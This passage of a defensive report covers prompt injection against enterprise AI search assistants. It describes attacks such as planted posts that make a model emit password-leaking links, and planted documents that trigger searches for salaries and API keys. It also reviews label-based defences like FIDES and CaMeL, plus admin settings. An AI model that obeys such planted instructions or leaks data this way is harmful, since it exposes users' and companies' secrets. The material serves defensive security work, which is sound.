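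This casts serious doubt on any low figure from a fixed test, including those of Ahmed and colleagues and many in system cards. The researchers had advantages that an ordinary criminal might lack, such as time, expertise and many attempts with clear feedback. An outsider attacking a company's assistant usually can't see its answers, but could buy the same product, fill it with invented documents and practise until an attack worked.

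Public competitions have found similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attacks over one month on agents built with 22 models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. The organisers used the data to build a benchmark, and its attacks succeeded against the tested agents nearly 100% of the time. Successful attacks also often worked on other models. Most attempts fail, but an attacker needs only one that works and can then reuse it.

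In a later competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to take control of an agent without its user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports that every model failed at least once. Gray Swan organised the competition with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States and with several AI companies, so the result doesn't depend only on a security vendor's choice of test.

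### Can the rate reach zero?

Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The argument doesn't depend on any success rate. Training can change how a model responds to a stranger's instructions, but can't give it a separate input for data. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

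Attack success rates are falling. In Gray Swan's general test, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and the rate has reached zero in some browser and coding tests. If progress continues, attacks might become too unreliable for criminals to bother with, just as good spam filters made email usable without catching every unwanted message.

But these results are compatible with David C's argument, because a model can become much harder to fool without becoming impossible to fool. Zero successes in a fixed test means that none of the attacks tried worked. The argument is about how language models work now, so it could be wrong if developers invent a kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart. David C says only that a complete fix "may" never arrive.

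Suppose 1,000 planted texts reach the model behind a company's assistant each year, and the company wants no more than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, each can have a success rate of only about 1 in 100,000. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on FrontierBreach is about 2,400 times higher. FrontierBreach uses unusually strong attacks, so the gap for ordinary ones may be much smaller.

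It would also be hard to prove that a model had reached this level. To be 95% confident of an attack success rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success. That is more than the total number of attacks on all 13 models in Gray Swan's competition. A new technique like the one Yang and colleagues found could also make the result out of date.

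## Can search be built so that a successful injection reveals nothing?

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted instructions, so a careful designer can assume that the model will eventually fail and consider what the rest of the system could still prevent. Microsoft (2025) says it designs its products this way, so that an injection can succeed without harming customers. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as filters and training, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model writes.

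A system can apply deterministic rules when it retrieves text, while it processes it, and when it displays an answer or contacts another service. These rules can stop most data theft, provided they cover every route by which data can leave. They are much less effective against false answers, and they make the assistant less useful.

### Keeping outside text away from private files

The simplest rule is to exclude outside content from the search. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but users would no longer get answers about clients' emails, and a colleague could still plant text in a shared document.

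A milder option is to search trusted and untrusted sources separately. The system would answer from internal files in one context and from outside email in another, then show the employee both answers. Planted text in an email could then expose only other outside emails, though one client could still steal another's messages unless the system also kept senders apart. No model would process both halves of a client briefing, so the employee would have to notice for herself that the client's complaint concerns a fault the engineers have already fixed.

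In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025) describe a prototype that refuses to combine an external email with internal files in the same query. They say this eliminates the route EchoLeak used, which is plausible, but they worked with a simulated assistant resembling Copilot, not the real product.

Their other results suggest that a rule covering only single queries is too weak. They studied attacks that draw out a secret over several turns, and in one simulation the attacker rebuilt a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. That attacker was questioning the assistant directly, so the result is weak evidence about planted text. But planted text can also carry over from one turn to the next. If an employee asks about a client's email and then about an internal file, the email may still be in the context when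 the file arrives, so the separation has to last for the whole conversation.

The system could also stop untrusted text from starting new searches. In GeminiJack, a planted budget document made Gemini search for salaries and API keys. If Gemini had chosen all its searches before reading any results, the attacker could have taken only what the budget question retrieved. The drawback is that some questions need a follow-up search. To find out what the company promised "the supplier who emailed this morning", the assistant has to read the email before it knows which supplier to search for.

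### How FIDES labels data

Information-flow control is a finer rule, under which the system labels data by origin and permitted readers and blocks any action the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents in FIDES, a Microsoft research system.

Every item in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. When the system combines items, the result is untrusted if any of them was. As in Denning's model, only people on every item's list may read the result.

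Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. Priya emails Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, emails Alex to ask about them. Alex tells an agent to deal with his unanswered mail. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without Alex's approval. The same rule would apply if Marco's email had contained an injection.

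A program outside the model checks the labels before the agent uses a tool, such as a function that sends a message. One policy allows consequential actions only if nothing untrusted influenced them. Another lets the agent send data only to people with permission to read it. The model can't change the labels, so manipulating it doesn't help the attacker.

Applied crudely, these policies would severely limit an assistant, because one untrusted email makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text in a variable. The main model sees only the variable's name, so it can pass the text on without reading it. If the task depends on the contents, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads them, and the system can restrict its answers to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023.

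The form of the answer limits how much information a stranger can get through. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so neither can hold an instruction to search for salaries.

### Asha's password, with labels

Asha's private note and Mallory's public post show where labels stop a theft. When Asha asks for her password, the search retrieves both texts. The model then follows the instructions in Mallory's post and writes a fake error message and a link that contains the password.

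| Text | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Asha's question | Yes | Anyone, by default |
| Asha's note | Yes | Asha |
| Mallory's post | No | Everyone in the workspace |
| The model's answer, with the link | No | Asha |

The answer is untrusted because the model read Mallory's post, and only Asha may read the answer because the model also read her note. Before displaying the link, the system checks who could receive the data in it. A link to an outside server counts as a public channel, since whoever runs the server can read the address. Mallory isn't a permitted reader, so although the model has already followed the injected instructions, the system removes the link before Asha can click it.

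Asha still doesn't get her password, only an error message without a link. If the system hides Mallory's post in a variable, the main model reads Asha's note but not the post, and gives her the password.

This works only if someone has set it up correctly. By default, FIDES checks only tool use and treats replies to the user as harmless, but in a search assistant the dangerous link appears in the reply. Costa and colleagues say that a developer can check replies as well, and Microsoft later suggested treating displayed links to unapproved sites as public channels.

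The label on Mallory's post also has to be right. In its work with GitHub, the code-hosting service, Microsoft labels everything from private repositories as trusted. A company that did the same with everything in its workspace would label Mallory's post as trusted. One of Microsoft's sample policies allows any message written in a trusted context, and a search assistant that applied that policy to links would let this link through. Labels that separate the company from the outside world would stop EchoLeak but could miss the Slack attack.

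### What the protection cost in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attack attempts succeeded. None succeeded when FIDES ran with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, about as many as with a simpler defence in which the model discards tools it doesn't need for the task.

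The count of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against the full system. Costa and colleagues judged none of them real, because they excluded cases where a policy had blocked the action, where the policy allowed it, or where the attack had only altered text. That is reasonable for a test of theft, but altered text may matter a good deal to the employee who reads it.

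The policies also stopped many legitimate tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | No protection | Labels and policies, nothing hidden | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

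Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the system in the middle column. The difference is about eight percentage points, so hiding text in variables helps. But a company would be starting from the system in the first column, and its completion rate would have fallen from 84% to 50%.

The drop was smaller on office tasks, which are the closest to enterprise search. In 95% of them, the main model didn't need to read untrusted text to choose its next step. Better models should also reduce the drop. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's lead over the labelled baseline doubled to 16%. Both models were old by 2026, and some of GPT-4o's failures came from confusing variable names, which a newer model would probably do less often.

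### CaMeL and a plan made in advance

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind helped develop. Its main model commits to a plan before it receives any retrieved text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, the main model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, a quarantined model extracts facts from emails and documents. CaMeL stores each fact with a record of its source and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before each tool call.

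Suppose an employee asks for the budget of the project mentioned in a client's latest email. The program would find the email, extract the project's name, search for its budget and show the result. This allows the follow-up search that a simple ban would prevent. Text planted in the email can't add a step that sends the budget to an outside address, because the program is written before the email is read. The text could still make the quarantined model return the name of a secret merger instead of the project's name. The search would then show merger documents, but only to the employee, who already has permission to read them, and the reader labels would prevent them from being sent to the client.

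*AutoDojo* (2026) retested CaMeL and another system-level defence, DRIFT, with five newer or cheaper models. Across the two defences, between 0% and 6.4% of attacks succeeded. Without a defence, up to 50.4% succeeded against one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When not under attack, the agents completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of their tasks, so a company could hardly predict how much usefulness it would lose unless it tested its own model.

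*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's cost "comparatively modest" and expects it to fall as models get better at planning and writing code. But in its own tests, *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. People expect a search to answer quickly, though the delay may not matter to someone who leaves an agent working for an hour.

### Successors and first deployments

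Newer systems try to track influence more precisely, so that one untrusted passage doesn't taint a whole answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which follows untrusted influence through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry, which checks whether an untrusted source influenced the sensitive details of an action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents. This seems worthwhile, since Chang and colleagues found a group of agents much easier to exploit than a single one.

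FlowSeal appears to show that labels can limit leaks with little loss in completed tasks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which puts a program between an agent and its tools to check everything the agent writes or shares. It kept leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of private items, while the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

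However, Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their tests. Their attacker is a person who asks someone's agent for private information. They argue that recent models handle injections well, citing OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often than an earlier model. This isn't very reassuring, given how often FrontierBreach's attacks still succeeded against the same model.

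In May 2026, Microsoft announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's connector for AI applications, and experimental label checks to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI.

The GitHub case closely resembles the Slack attack. A stranger posts a bug report in a public repository, containing instructions to copy material from a private repository into a public comment. A developer's agent reads the report and fetches the private material. Its context is now both untrusted and private, so the policy blocks it from posting publicly.

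Neither release covers Microsoft 365 Copilot's own search, where the ReLeak attacks worked that summer. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to some of its connectors for workplace data, which a developer could use to build a labelled assistant over a company's email and Teams messages. Someone would have to write a labelling function and a policy for each additional tool, or accept one of the built-in policies.

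### Closing the exits

Output restrictions don't require labels. An assistant can refuse to display outside images, remove links the model composed, and open only approved web pages. Microsoft stopped displaying outside images after Rehberger reported a leak through images, and also blocks certain untrusted links. EchoLeak and its successors got around such blocks by using a form of link that a filter missed or a permitted service that would pass data on.

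The security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that EchoLeak's image trick couldn't work on Gemini because Gemini detects external image addresses and won't display them. But GeminiJack used an image to take data out of Gemini Enterprise. The safeguard may not have covered that product, or may have caught images in Markdown but not in HTML. Either way, a block on images has to apply to the finished page in every product that displays the model's answers.

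A stricter design wouldn't let the model write web addresses at all. The model would cite a retrieved passage by number, and the interface would insert the address it already had on record. The model could still cite Mallory's post, but it couldn't add a password to the post's address. Employees would lose little, because they mostly need a search assistant to link to the source.

Tools that open web pages are harder to restrict in this way. ChatGPT opened only addresses it had received in full, but the ZombieAgent attack still spelled out secrets through the order in which ChatGPT opened them. An assistant that reads private files could instead use stored copies of web pages, so that no outside server receives a record of what it reads, but the copies would sometimes be out of date.

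### What an obedient model can still do

A hidden instruction can still corrupt an answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The labels allow this because the summary goes only to someone permitted to read it. A policy could also require trusted content, but then the assistant couldn't summarise outside email.

Phishing also remains possible, because an answer without links can still tell an employee to phone a number or type in a web address. The system tracks whether untrusted text influenced an answer, so it could show a warning when it did. But in a company that receives a lot of outside email, the warning would appear constantly and people would probably stop reading it. Requests for approval have the same weakness, which Costa and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue".

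Labels protect only the routes that somebody has labelled. In Agent Framework's experimental version, a data source without a label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. It probably should be for a security feature, even though new users would see more blocked actions. Routes can be easy to overlook, as in the saved-file attack on Copilot, where a developer would have had to treat saving a document to the employee's own OneDrive as sending data to the public, because Microsoft's servers later visited the link in the document.

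A patient attacker can also extract private data from the pattern of an agent's actions. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that private data doesn't flow directly into a public action. It doesn't stop the indirect leaks that Denning described, in which each choice between two visible actions can reveal one bit. A random password of 20 letters and digits contains 20 × log₂ 62, or about 119 bits, so about 119 such choices could reveal it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, and that such leaks can be made efficient.

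To close this gap, a system would have to forbid almost all publicly visible actions after the agent has read something private. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive for agents in general. The restriction is much easier to accept in a search assistant, which can read a company's files and answer an employee without contacting anyone outside the company.

Shim and colleagues found that an agent can leak private data without writing any of it. The attacker mixes real and invented records on a shared page and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete the real records, which shows the attacker which ones they are. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack exposed 34.7% of the private items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

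### When the person asking is the attacker

Some research on "secure" retrieval addresses a different danger, in which the attacker types the question and tries to make the model reveal what it should withhold. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026), for example, considers an organisation that lets outsiders question its private documents, as a hospital might with records that contain patients' names.

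SD-RAG removes sensitive information from the retrieved passages before the answering model sees them. Administrators write the rules in ordinary language, such as "hide patients' names." A separate model applies the relevant rules without seeing the user's question, so a hostile question can't influence it. Al Masoud and colleagues report that SD-RAG improved their privacy score by up to 58%.

SD-RAG assumes that only trusted people can write to the document collection, an assumption that fails in indirect prompt injection. Mallory's post would reach the redacting model as trusted text. The redaction is also wrong for enterprise search, because a rule that hid passwords would stop Mallory's theft but also stop Asha from finding her own password. SD-RAG could still help a company that wants to keep certain secrets out of AI answers altogether.

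### What administrators can switch on

Customers can't add FIDES to a finished product, but they can restrict what some assistants read and which services those assistants contact. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that protections for retrieval commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality, and the settings from Microsoft and OpenAI do too.

| Setting | What it restricts | What the employee loses |
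|---|---|---|
| Copilot: exclude external email | Email from outside the organisation | Answers about clients, suppliers and partners |
| Copilot: exclude labelled items | Files and emails with chosen sensitivity labels | Answers drawn from the most sensitive documents |
| Copilot: limit web search | Web search for prompts containing sensitive data | Current information from the web for those prompts |
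| ChatGPT: Lockdown Mode | Live browsing, web images, deep research and agent mode | Fresh web results and longer automated research |

The setting for external email is the most relevant to EchoLeak and ReLeak. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) explains that the emails stay in employees' inboxes but Copilot can't summarise them or use them in answers. The setting is off by default. It has been in public preview since June 2026, and in November Microsoft postponed its general release from January to June 2027. The new planned date is nearly two and a half years after Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025.

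Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the preview with a message from Google about payments, and Copilot could no longer find it. The block also covers messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so employees may suddenly get different answers to the same question. The block treats a sister company with its own Microsoft 365 account as external. The article suggests using groups called administrative units to limit the block to likely targets, such as executives. Microsoft's general documentation for Copilot policies says those units are unsupported, so an administrator should check that the limit works.

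Excluding labelled files keeps the most valuable documents out of Copilot's context, though planted text may still reach it. According to the documentation, the rule covers only files stored in SharePoint Online and OneDrive and emails sent since the start of 2025, and it doesn't cover calendar invitations. It also depends on somebody having labelled the right documents.

Microsoft's restriction on web search checks what the employee types. An innocent question would pass, even if Copilot then retrieved a card number and an instruction to search the web for it. Administrators can also exclude up to 1,000 domains from Copilot's web results, according to Microsoft (2026). This helps keep out unreliable sites, but an attacker can register a domain that isn't on the list.

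OpenAI takes a broader approach with Lockdown Mode, which Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) reported in February. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes it as an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages and may not display images in ordinary answers. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions in a file can still cause a wrong answer and that data could leave through connected apps.

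For enterprise search, those apps matter more than the web. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn them off in company-managed workspaces, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against using any untrusted app, and against letting even a trusted app write where an attacker might see the result. It considers reading from trusted apps less likely to leak data, but warns that these apps can still supply the data an attacker wants. A company that followed this advice could keep most of its internal search, but would give up features such as automatic replies to customers' support tickets.
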